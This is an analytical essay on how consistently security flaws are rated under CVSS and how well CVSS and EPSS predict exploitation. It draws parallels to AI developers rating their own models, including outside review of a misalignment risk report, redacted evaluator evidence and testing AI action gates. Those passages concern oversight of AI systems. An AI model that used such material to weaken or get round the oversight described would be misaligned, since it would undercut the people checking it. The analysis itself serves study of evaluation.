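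Outside review depends on what reviewers are allowed to see and say. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which let METR examine much more (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. As a result, the public got a better-informed verdict but could not check most of the evidence behind it.

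SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. Timing is another weakness, since METR published its review of automated research on 5 November, nearly four months after the cutoff date for the models it covered, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

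Fixed questions make it harder to skew a judgement unnoticed. Because Anthropic had published a safety verdict in February, readers could see in August that the company had downgraded it. Anthropic's policy also prescribes what a risk report must contain. CISA's tree goes further, because it fixes the action for every set of answers before anyone examines a particular flaw. An analyst who wants to avoid the "Act" outcome has to change an answer, and a colleague can ask for the evidence behind it. Anthropic's executives, by contrast, could accept every finding in a risk report and still weigh the same findings differently at the next release.

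## Whether assessors give the same rating

Few people rate the same AI model, so it is hard to tell whether a different team would have put it at the same level. Software flaws are easier to study because two or more organisations often score the same CVE, and researchers can give the same description to many security professionals and compare their answers.

### A test with 196 CVSS users

Wunder and colleagues recruited 196 people who used CVSS at work and had done so for 6.5 years on average. In the winter of 2020–21, a group of 97 rated four flaws under version 3.1, and the other 99 rated four others. The researchers mostly chose common flaws and metrics that experienced assessors had told them caused arguments, so the results describe contentious cases rather than the average CVE.

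They concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, because these metrics depend least on knowing the particular software. To measure agreement they used Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of people's answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

- Finn's coefficient = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance expected by chance)

The coefficient is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and about 0 if the answers vary as much as random guesses would. It can be low even when a clear majority agrees. Suppose a question has two possible answers, coded 0 and 1, so the variance expected by chance is 0.25. If 76% of people choose one answer, the observed variance is 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18, and the coefficient is about 0.27. A split of 90 to 10 gives 0.64.

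| Flaw | Metric | How people answered | Finn's coefficient | Answer in line with FIRST's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious image in a PDF opened in Google Chrome | Attack Vector | About 70% Network, 30% Local | 0.33 | Network |
| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | About 60% Local, 40% Network | 0.21 | Local |
| Banking app that doesn't check a server's certificate | Attack Vector | About 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent | 0.75 | Network |
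| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | 76% Required | 0.25 | Required |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | 58% Required | 0.02 | Required |
| Five flaws, including both kinds of cross-site scripting | Scope | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | 0.04 to 0.08 | Changed for cross-site scripting, Unchanged for the rest |

The coefficient of 0.75 for the banking app is much higher than the others mainly because of how Finn's coefficient is calculated. It treats the answers as steps on a scale, so a split between Network and Adjacent, which are one step apart, counts as a smaller disagreement than a similar split between Network and Local, which are two steps apart.

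In reflected cross-site scripting, the attacker has to get the victim to click a malicious link. In the stored kind, the attacker plants the script on the website, where it runs for everyone who visits the page. FIRST counts that visit as user interaction, but 42% of the participants didn't choose Required. For the stored flaw in the study, which an attacker needs an account to exploit, choosing None instead of Required raises the score only from 5.4 to 6.4, and both are Medium. In the earlier example, where the attacker needs no account, the same change raises the score past 7.0.

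The answers on Scope were worse than the coefficients suggest. About 60% of participants chose Unchanged whatever the flaw, so most were wrong about cross-site scripting, which should be rated Changed. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The choice can change a flaw's severity category. The Chrome flaw scores 8.8 (High) with an Unchanged scope and 9.6 (Critical) with a Changed one. FIRST was right to remove this metric from version 4.0.

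Each group also rated a weakness that arguably isn't a vulnerability. One was a web server that reveals its version number, and the other was a cookie missing a protective setting. Neither does damage without some other flaw, so a score of 0 would be defensible, but fewer than one in ten participants gave it. One participant had decided beforehand that the severity should be Low and chose Physical for the attack vector, which was plainly false, to get that rating. If the vector string is published, a colleague can at least notice the false answer.

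### Why experience didn't help

Wunder and colleagues looked for personal traits that explained who gave answers in line with FIRST's guidance. The number of years someone had used CVSS made no difference. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, and so did people who knew how the documents resolve certain tricky cases. But all the factors together explained only about 12% of the variation.

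About 30% of the participants had never read the documents. When asked what the Availability metric covers, 112 of the 196 participants included the availability of data, but FIRST defines the metric as covering only the operation of the affected component. 74 gave the right answer. The guidance is also spread across three documents, which must discourage people who typically spend five minutes on a score.

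Assessors' finished scores probably differ less than the ratings in the study. Participants rated brief descriptions alone, while assessors at work often know the software well and can ask a colleague. Participants reported that an average of ten people are usually involved in an assessment, and 55% said that others always or often review their scores. However, an older survey of 384 people, which Wunder and colleagues cite, suggests that the choice of contentious flaws doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Seven of the ten flaws each person rated under version 2 were picked at random, yet 38% of the ratings were in a different severity band from NVD's.

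### The same people nine months later

In the autumn of 2021, 59 of the participants returned for a second round. Each rated two flaws from the first round again, along with two new ones as distractors. Wunder and colleagues report that severity changed for 68% of these people. This is the share of people, not ratings, so it means that about 40 of the 59 put at least one of their two repeated flaws in a different severity band.

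| Repeated flaw | People | Same band | Lower band | Higher band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing cookie setting | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 118 | 67 | 24 | 27 |

Assessors changed 51 of the 118 ratings, or 43%. This fits the figure counted by assessor, since someone with a 57% chance of repeating each rating has a 0.57 × 0.57, or 32%, chance of repeating both. *Consistency of CVSS*, the study's public summary from FAU, the university in Erlangen where most of the researchers work, gives a range of 35% to 55% for single flaws.

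Leaving out the two flaws that may not deserve a score, 25 of 59 ratings (42%) still changed, so those two flaws don't explain the result. Nearly as many ratings fell as rose, so the assessors hadn't become stricter or more lenient. The changes look like noise, which limits how far two different people can be expected to agree. If an assessor can't reproduce their own rating after nine months, an auditor who arrives at a different band hasn't shown that the original was careless.

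A change in severity band doesn't always change what an organisation has to do. Moving a flaw from Low to Medium turns a pass into a fail on a payment-card scan, but it doesn't affect the Cyber Essentials deadline, which depends on whether the score reaches 7.

The participants knew about these problems and mostly accepted them. Wunder and colleagues report that 85% found CVSS inconsistent and 80% still found it useful. The 85% probably refers to people who agreed that scores depend on who calculates them, because only about half agreed that CVSS is too inconsistent. The participant who called the system a "veneer of objectivity" also compared it to democracy, as flawed but better than the alternatives.

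### NVD against the organisations that issue CVEs

Assessors also disagree in the scores they publish under normal working conditions. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) collected 44,180 CVEs that both NVD and a CNA had scored under version 3.1 by January 2025. It counted how many of the eight metrics differed for each CVE, then took the median for each CNA. The median was at least one for 194 of the 266 CNAs (73%), which means that NVD and each of those CNAs disagreed on at least one metric for at least half of the CVEs they both scored.

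This figure gives a CNA with a handful of CVEs the same weight as one with thousands, but counting individual CVEs gives a similar result. In the data Zhang and colleagues used for their regressions, the two scores differed for 26,931 of 43,997 CVEs, or 61%.

The disagreement is very uneven. The next table shows how often some of the larger CNAs differed from NVD on four metrics, as a share of the CVEs that both scored.

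| CNA | CVEs scored by both | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | User Interaction | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDB, a vulnerability database | 4,742 | 3% | 49% | 2% | 82% |
| Wordfence, a security firm for WordPress sites | 2,132 | 8% | 3% | 45% | 9% |
| Microsoft | 1,905 | 10% | 11% | 7% | 9% |
| Intel | 540 | 50% | 10% | 39% | 17% |
| Oracle | 335 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

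Wordfence and NVD agree on nearly everything except User Interaction. This suggests that they follow different rules for that metric, since careless mistakes would be spread more evenly over all the metrics. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, CVE-2023-7063, the disagreement over User Interaction alone puts the flaw in a different severity band. A consistent difference like this is easier to deal with than random error, because a company that knows about it can correct for it, and the two organisations could remove it by agreeing on a rule.

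### Who scores, and who scores first

Zhang and colleagues used a regression to find which kinds of CNA are most likely to give scores that differ from NVD's. The results are in odds, meaning the chance that the scores differ divided by the chance that they agree. Multiplying even odds by 1.9 raises the chance of a difference from 50% to 66%.

They report that the odds of a difference between the CNA and NVD were 1.9 times as high for vendors as for other CNAs, 9.8 times as high for security researchers, and 1.8 times as high for national and other computer emergency response teams. Open-source projects and hosted services, such as cloud platforms, differed less than others. The odds were also about eight times as high when the CNA published its score before NVD did.

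These effects depend on each other, so the headline figures apply only to some of the cases. Combining the published coefficients gives a fuller picture:

| Type of CNA | Odds of differing, compared with other CNAs, when NVD scored first | The same when the CNA scored first |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Researcher | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| Emergency response team | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Open-source project | 0.8 | 0.9 |
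| Hosted service | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Vendors that score first are less likely to disagree with NVD than other CNAs that score first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that NVD's analysts are more inclined to follow a vendor because it knows the product. This makes agreement harder to interpret, since a second assessor who has seen the first score may be deferring to it rather than reaching the same conclusion independently.

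The direction of the differences is less clear than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They write that vendors who disagree with NVD tend to score about 1.2 points higher than NVD, but in their regression 1.2 is the gap between vendors and other CNAs. The regression's baseline is 1.5 points below NVD, so a typical vendor scores about 0.3 points below NVD. The type of CNA and the other factors explain only about 12% of the variation in the size of the gap, so adjusting a particular vendor's scores by a fixed amount would be unwise.

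### When both scores are right

Zhang and colleagues asked NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts to explain the differences, and grouped the answers into eight causes:

- The scores can describe different situations. A Linux distributor may switch on a security feature by default that the original software lacks, which makes the flaw harder to exploit in its version.
- The organisations may classify the type of weakness or the affected product differently.
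- A CNA may publish its reasons only for unusual answers.
- Somebody may submit wrong or incomplete data.
- The description of the flaw may be too short to support an answer.
- The CNA may have information that NVD lacks, such as working attack code.
- One flaw may allow several attacks, some easier and some more damaging, and the organisations may score different ones.
- CVSS's own definitions may be ambiguous.

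Short descriptions and missing information were the most common causes in the 12 CVEs that Zhang and colleagues chose as examples, each appearing in five. Only some of the eight causes are errors. Miranda et al. (2025), in *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches*, also assume that CNAs consider a flaw's context within a particular product. If so, NVD's score and the CNA's can both be correct, and a company should use the one that matches the product it runs.

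One of the examples is CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in runC. This program runs containers, which are packages that keep an application apart from the rest of the machine, and the flaw lets an attacker break out of one. Two analysts who had carried out the attack themselves scored it for the study. The scores below follow from everyone's answers, which differed on two metrics:

| Assessor | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | Score |
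|---|---|---|---|
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Analysts who carried out the attack | Low | High | 7.7 |

The analysts said an attacker needs full administrator rights inside the container, which none of the published scores reflected. They still gave the flaw the same 7.7 as Red Hat, whose answers on both metrics were different. Assessors can therefore agree on a score while disagreeing about the flaw. Different scores can also lead to the same decision. All five assessors put the flaw in the High band, so a rule with a cutoff of 7.0 would have treated it the same way whichever score it used.

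Some organisations' own ratings are also inconsistent. Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *The Flaw Within*, examined NVD's entries up to March 2023 and found 2,234 groups of CVEs with word-for-word identical descriptions. The scores differed within 528 of these groups (24%). For example, three flaws in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup product had the same one-sentence description but scores ranging from Medium to Critical.

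However, flaws with identical descriptions can differ, because some CNAs write descriptions from a template and leave out details that distinguish them. In the 2026 study, also requiring the same type of weakness and the same product reduced the number of Microsoft's groups with conflicting scores from 207 to 75. Those 75 were still 47% of its remaining groups, compared with 10% for Cisco and none for Dell. Dell's result shows that an organisation can score consistently, at least when judged by its own descriptions.

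### Whether agreement has improved since 2025

Zhang and colleagues also report a large improvement in agreement. Before 2025, 48% of CNAs differed from NVD on a median of at least one metric. Between February 2025 and March 2026, 16% did.

The figure falls from 73% to 48% when it includes 27,942 CVEs that only the CNA had scored and counts each as perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues counted them this way because NVD's analysts told them that people may take a CNA's score as accepted if NVD has finished its analysis without adding its own, and most users simply download whatever score is there. The 48% therefore describes what users see, but a missing NVD score doesn't show that NVD agreed with the CNA.

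The same assumption could produce the later fall as well, because NVD now scores fewer CVEs itself. Suppose a CNA publishes 100 CVEs a year, and NVD disagrees with 60% of those it scores:

| NVD scores | CVEs with a difference | CVEs counted as agreement | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | 40 | At least one metric |
| 50 | 30 | 70 | None |

This CNA would move from the group that disagrees to the group that agrees, though neither side had changed the way it scores.

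There may also be some real improvement. One CNA told the researchers that it had begun to write fuller descriptions, and the share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%. But among descriptions of 10 to 30 words, conflicting scores for identical text became more common after 2025. VulDB's median stayed at three metrics. The later period also has fewer CNAs, 174 instead of 288. Recalculating the 73% figure for CVEs that both sides scored after January 2025 would settle the matter. Until someone publishes that result, the fall to 16% is weak evidence that assessors agree more than they did.

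### The evidence in favour of CVSS

*Can the Common Vulnerability Scoring System be Trusted?* (Johnson et al., 2016) reached a more favourable conclusion, that the scores were largely trustworthy except for a few metrics. It compared the scores in several vulnerability databases and used a Bayesian method to infer the most likely true value of each metric. Any such method has to infer the true values from the databases themselves, so it can treat a mistake as correct if the databases all make it or copy it from one another.

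Their conclusion can be reconciled with the later studies. An assessor can get most metrics right on most flaws and still disagree with NVD about the whole vector, because two vectors match only if all eight metrics do. If two assessors agreed on each metric 90% of the time, and the metrics were independent, they would agree on all eight only 43% of the time.

NIST's study of the formula, by Mell and colleagues, is also favourable, but it tests a different step. Twelve members of FIRST's CVSS group compared the severity of 66 combinations of answers, which together cover 90% of the CVEs in NVD. The formula came very close to their pooled opinion. Mell and colleagues gave the experts the answers for each type of flaw, so the study can't show whether people would have chosen the same ones.

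The individual experts disagreed more. On average, an expert's ranking was inconsistent with the others' for 22.5% of the pairs of combinations, and reversed the order for 14.4%. One expert's ranking was inconsistent with the others' for 82.1% of the pairs, and when the researchers looked into why, they found that the expert had entered it backwards. Another expert finished in 43 minutes, when the average was three and a half hours, and offered to redo the ranking. The second attempt was inconsistent with the first for 27.9% of the pairs.

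Experts who look at the same eight answers rank flaws differently, and even one expert may rank them differently on different days. This is a good argument for a formula like CVSS, which always gives the same score for the same answers, though assessors can still disagree about the answers themselves. Pooling rankings also helps by limiting the effect of one expert's inconsistency. When the researchers replaced the hasty expert's first ranking with the second, the main results hardly changed, because eleven other people were also voting.

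### How AI developers decide borderline cases

An AI developer usually rates its own models, so there are few pairs of ratings to compare. The best example is the dispute between Anthropic and METR over automated research. Anthropic's central estimate and one of METR's calculations both came out just under the threshold of 2, which is unusually close by CVSS standards. Even so, METR thought the models might have crossed the threshold, while Anthropic placed them below it in its public report.

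CVSS assessors mostly disagree about the inputs, but here the two sides had nearly the same number and disagreed about how to handle its uncertainty. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Two assessors who accept that estimate can still disagree if one asks whether the threshold has probably been crossed and the other asks whether it may have been. More precise measurement would help, as would a rule for how likely a crossing must be before the safeguards apply.

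Developers have used both standards of proof. OpenAI (with Astra) and Anthropic (with its ASL-3 protections) acted before they had proof of danger, but Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 despite some uncertainty. There may be good reasons for the difference, since a stricter level is more burdensome and a false alarm there does more harm.

Software assessors also differ in how they treat missing evidence. NVD's analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may have to assume the worst case when a description leaves out something important. A vendor that knows the missing fact doesn't have to assume anything, so the two scores differ. FIRST could reduce some of this disagreement by requiring longer descriptions. An AI developer could reduce some of it by stating in advance what it will assume when a test is inconclusive.

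Asking a panel of experts doesn't remove the problem. In the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, yet the plans scored poorly for feasibility. These two measurements supported different conclusions, and Anthropic's staff still had to decide which one to rely on.

### Grading the safety frameworks

Outsiders have rated the companies' frameworks more often than their models. Stelling and colleagues, whose overall results ranged from 8% to 34%, scored each of 65 criteria on a scale with seven steps: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. The criteria form four groups of equal weight. These are the results for the five companies with the highest totals:

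| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |

A company that adopted all the best practices from the twelve frameworks would score 54%. Most of the companies could therefore improve considerably by adopting practices that others already use. Anthropic's scores are for the policy in force in May 2025, which it has since rewritten.

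Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on the weights. Without governance, Anthropic would average 29% and OpenAI 33%. Neither order is wrong, because the order depends on how much governance should count. Stelling and colleagues set the weights by their own judgement, as FIRST did for CVSS.

The researchers are open about how much judgement the scoring took. One of them first scored the criteria in three of the groups, and another scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until little disagreement was left. This probably improved the scores, but they can't show whether assessors would agree, because nobody scored the frameworks independently. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had also helped G42 write its framework. Readers can check the scores against published quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and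 criterion, which is far more than most CVSS scores come with.

The researchers acknowledge that the boundary between 25% and 50% on a criterion isn't sharp. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, a difference of 25 points on one would change the total by only 0.4 points. But the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is so small that three such differences in the same direction could close it. In CVSS, which has only eight metrics, one answer can change the score by a full point out of ten.

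Other assessors ranked the companies in a different order. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, also ranked Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded only the written frameworks, and that Meta's describes threats and monitoring in more detail. The other two also considered safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models. As with the Linux distributor and NVD, the ratings can all be right because they measure different things. A regulator using one of them would have to decide whether the company's promises or its conduct mattered.

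The wording of the frameworks gives assessors more to disagree about. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. CVSS assessors can't agree on whether visiting a web page counts as user interaction, a much narrower question than whether a model could increase harm on a severe scale.

### AI models as severity raters

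A language model could score every flaw or action by the same method and without fatigue, but the reliability of its ratings depends on its training data. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt CVSS-BERT, a program that reads the description of a flaw and predicts the answer for each metric. They tested it separately on the flaws of each CNA, after removing any descriptions used in training.

The program's predictions became less accurate across the CNAs. For User Interaction in Wordfence's flaws, accuracy was about 40% lower than the program's developers had reported. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for Privileges Required and the three damage metrics in VulDB's flaws. Wordfence and VulDB disagree with NVD on these same metrics. The program had learned one organisation's scoring habits along with whatever it learned about severity, so it was less accurate where another organisation's habits differed.

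Large language models can pick up such habits too. In a study that Zhang and colleagues cite, the models predicted individual CNAs' scores with more than 70% accuracy. That would be useful to a vendor that wants new scores to match its old ones, but it is less reassuring for a company that wants an impartial opinion from a model, because a model that often agrees with human assessors may only be imitating those particular people.

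Action gates have the same weakness, though there is less published data on it. There is no record of disputed AURA scores that a company could use to learn what the language model tends to get wrong. When AURA reuses a stored score, it repeats the earlier rating exactly, unlike the 59 people in the follow-up survey, but only because it doesn't make a new judgement.

A company can test such a gate before relying on it. It could have two staff members separately rate 200 past actions, and run the model twice on each action, with the description reworded the second time. If the staff agree on 90% of the decisions to allow or block, but the model changes 20% of its decisions when only the wording changes, the model isn't ready to make those decisions alone. If the staff agree on only 60%, the company should rewrite its definitions first, because no model can match a standard that the people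 who wrote it don't agree on.

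## Whether CVSS severity predicts exploitation

Severity scores could be useful on average even if assessors often disagree about a flaw, provided attackers mostly exploit high-scoring flaws. Researchers have checked this by applying a score cutoff to thousands of flaws and counting the ones attackers later exploited.

### Efficiency and coverage

Jacobs and Roytman, in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, a conference presentation, sorted 6,550 flaws by CVSS score and by whether anyone had exploited them within a year of publication. With a cutoff of 7.0, the counts were:

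| | Exploited | No recorded exploitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 7.0 or above | 173 | 2,600 | 2,773 |
| Score below 7.0 | 103 | 3,674 | 3,777 |
| Total | 276 | 6,274 | 6,550 |

Three measures follow from the table:

- Efficiency, the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploited: 173 ÷ 2,773 = 6.2%
- Coverage, the share of exploited flaws that the cutoff flagged: 173 ÷ 276 = 62.7%
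- Effort, the share of all flaws that the cutoff flagged: 2,773 ÷ 6,550 = 42.3%

Coverage has to be judged against effort, because a company can reach 100% coverage by patching everything. If the company picked 42.3% of the flaws at random, it would on average catch 42.3% of the exploited ones. The cutoff caught 62.7%, about 1.5 times as many. Attackers are known to have exploited 6.2% of the flaws above the cutoff and 2.7% of those below it, so the score gives some information about exploitation. But 94% of the flaws marked urgent had no known exploitation.

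### How few flaws attackers use

Efficiency depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all flaws that attackers exploit. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws that the security firm VulnCheck added to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. That is 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

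This ratio compares two different groups of CVEs, since attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. VulnCheck (2026) instead followed only the 2025 CVEs and found that attackers had exploited about 1% of them by the end of that year. That share will grow as more attacks come to light. The share in the sensor records behind EPSS is much higher, at 6.4%, because those records cover more than six years and include failed attempts. Efficiency figures are therefore hard to compare between studies with different base rates.

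The base rate also changes over time. According to Garrity, published CVEs grew by 45% from one half-year to the next, while newly exploited flaws grew by 10%. If a cutoff keeps flagging the same share of flaws and covering the same share of the exploited ones, its efficiency falls by about a quarter (1.10 ÷ 1.45 = 0.76), even though the scores are no worse. Flaws found with the help of AI don't seem to be unusually attractive to attackers. Garrity could identify 1,061 of them, and attackers had used 14 (1.3%).

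### Tests of CVSS cutoffs

*Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) uses a method that doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer. The doctors started with patients who had the disease, found similar people who didn't, and looked back at who had smoked. In the software version, flaws that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks correspond to the patients, and a high CVSS score corresponds to smoking. An earlier version of the study, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), describes drawing random samples of flaws 400 times so that the result wouldn't depend on a single sample.

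*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score reduced risk by a negligible amount. Fixing high-scoring flaws only if attack code had also been published helped somewhat. Fixing flaws for which criminals were selling attacks on the black market helped most, about as much as wearing a seat belt. The paper also argued that the industry had no good way to rule out flaws that nobody needed to worry about.

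The result may understate how well CVSS predicts exploitation. The researchers wanted to hold constant factors that included a flaw's effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are themselves part of the score. Flaws that do the same damage have more similar scores, so comparing them leaves the score able to explain less of the difference in exploitation.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020), in *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction*, tested the cutoffs using CVSS version 2 scores for about 76,000 CVEs from 2009 to 2018. Attackers had exploited 5.5% of these CVEs.

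| Cutoff | Flaws flagged | Efficiency | Coverage | Coverage of a random list of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,686 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| 9 and above | 11,477 | 17.8% | 48.7% | 15.2% |
| 8 and above | 21,990 | 12.1% | 63.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 and above | 34,530 | 9.0% | 74.3% | 45.7% |
| 6 and above | 38,674 | 8.3% | 76.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 and above | 52,906 | 6.9% | 87.1% | 70.0% |
| 4 and above | 71,908 | 5.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% |

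The payment-card cutoff of 4.0 would have flagged 95% of these flaws, so it barely narrows the list. A cutoff of 9 did more than three times as well as chance. Subtracting each row from the next gives approximate exploitation rates for separate ranges of scores: 1.7% below 4, 2.7% from 4 to 6.9, 4.6% from 7 to 8.9, and 17.8% from 9 up. The rate rises with each range, but most of the increase comes at 9 and above. Flaws from 7 to 8.9 were a little less likely to be exploited than the average flaw, so a cutoff of 7 works mainly because it includes the flaws at 9 and above.

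A better formula would not have helped much, because the individual CVSS answers contain little more information about exploitation than the score does. A machine-learning model given those answers reached an efficiency of 18.8% and a coverage of 50.2%, barely better than the cutoff of 9. A flaw's presence in Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made attacks, was far more informative. Patching only the 1,208 flaws in Metasploit gave an efficiency of 63.2% and nearly the same coverage as patching all 4,686 that scored 10. But about half of all exploited flaws had no published attack code, so a company that waited for such code before patching would have missed them.

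In a 2023 study, Jacobs and colleagues compared CVSS and EPSS scores from 1 December 2022 with attacks over the next 30 days. A CVSS cutoff of 7.0 covered 82.1% of the exploited flaws but flagged about 110,000 CVEs, 58.1% of the total. An EPSS cutoff of 0.088 gave the same coverage while flagging fewer than 14,000.

Another comparison used two lists of equal size, each with about 15% of all flaws. The CVSS list, which included flaws scored 9.1 or higher, had a coverage of 33.5% and an efficiency of 6.1%, against 90.4% and 24.1% for the EPSS list. The EPSS figures imply that attackers used 4.0% of all flaws that month, but the CVSS figures imply 2.7%, so the two calculations may have used different sets of flaws. EPSS's lead is too large for this discrepancy to change which system did better.

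Empirical Security published a similar comparison for about 239,000 CVEs when it released version 4 of EPSS in March 2025. A CVSS cutoff of 7.0 flagged 50.7% of the flaws, with a coverage of 74.6% and an efficiency of about 6%. At roughly the same coverage, EPSS flagged 6% of the flaws, with an efficiency of 47%.

| Test of a 7.0 cutoff | Effort | Coverage | Coverage ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Roytman | 42.3% | 62.7% | 1.5 |
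| Jacobs and colleagues, 2020 | 45.7% | 74.3% | 1.6 |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2023 | 58.1% | 82.1% | 1.4 |
| Empirical Security, 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | 1.5 |

The last column varies little, even though the tests span two versions of CVSS and several definitions of exploitation. A cutoff of 7.0 does about one and a half times as well as picking flaws at random. But the four tests aren't independent, because Jay Jacobs, one of the creators of EPSS, worked on all of them, and they use data from some of the same sensors.

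EPSS also has an advantage over CVSS in these comparisons because its developers train it on records from the same sensors that later supply the test results. It can learn what those sensors tend to detect, such as attacks on internet-facing machines, while CVSS was not fitted to those records. A fairer test would use exploitation records from another source, and KEV is the obvious candidate.

### Exploited flaws with high severity and low probability

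Koscinski and colleagues used KEV in a study whose results seem at first to favour CVSS. They collected 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly updates from April to July 2024 and rated them with CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, a tool that predicts exploitation from a flaw's description and the affected product's record. Thirteen of the 600 were in KEV. CVSS scored 12 of these above 7, while EPSS scored nine below 0.1 and only one above 0.7, and had no score for the other three.

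Twelve out of 13 is less impressive than it sounds, because more than half of all 600 flaws were also in that range. If the share was 80%, a random selection of the same number of flaws would include about ten of the 13.

The four systems hardly agreed with one another. The researchers sorted the ratings into bins and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between different systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03, and only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. The binning partly explains the low kappa values. To compare CVSS with EPSS, the researchers divided each scale into ten equal steps. EPSS put nearly every flaw in the lowest step and CVSS put almost none there, so kappa would be close to zero even if both systems ranked the flaws in the same order. Their actual rank correlation was weak to moderate. *When Cyber Scoring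 Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen et al., 2026) cites a much larger analysis, of about 132,000 CVSS scores and 270,000 EPSS records, that found no clear correlation between the two.

Koscinski and colleagues then looked up the EPSS history of all 1,226 flaws in KEV at the time, using the score at the start of each month before the flaw entered the catalogue. Only 19.9% of the flaws had reached 0.5, and 8.3% had reached 0.9. Another 22.4% had no earlier score, often because EPSS can't score a flaw that nobody has published. Among the flaws that did have a score, about 26% had reached 0.5.

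The researchers concluded that EPSS "rarely predicted exploitability". Their figures do show that a company with a cutoff of 0.5 would have missed most of the flaws in KEV. They don't show that the probabilities were wrong. Suppose EPSS gives 10,000 flaws a 1% chance each and another 100 flaws a 60% chance each, and every one of these estimates is exactly right:

| EPSS score | Flaws | Exploited within 30 days |
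|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 |

Of the 160 exploited flaws, 100 (63%) had a score of only 1%. Low-scoring flaws are so numerous that they account for many of the attacks even when the forecast is perfectly calibrated. To test calibration, a researcher has to take all the flaws with a 1% score and count how many attackers exploited. A study that starts from KEV can't do this because it leaves out the flaws that attackers didn't exploit.

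The time window also matters, because a flaw can enter KEV years after publication and small monthly chances of exploitation add up, as they do in the LEV metric. A flaw whose EPSS score stays at 0.03, a 3% chance each month, has a 52% chance of being exploited over two years.

Jacobs and colleagues grouped flaws by the probability of exploitation that EPSS predicted, and the share exploited in each group closely matched the prediction. They also reported a Brier score of 0.0162, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for exploitation, 0 for none). Attackers exploited about 4% of flaws that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS had less than half that error, at least for attacks its own sensors could detect.

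### Lists of equal size

Comparing a CVSS cutoff of 7 with an EPSS cutoff of 0.5 is also unfair because the first flags more than half of all flaws and the second only a few per cent. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) avoided this by comparing the top 5% of flaws under each system. They used archived data to rebuild each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication, so no later information could affect the ranking. They removed flaws already in KEV before selecting the top 5%, then counted how many of the selected flaws CISA added to KEV in the following 180 days.

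| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published 1 January to 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible flaws | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, on the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
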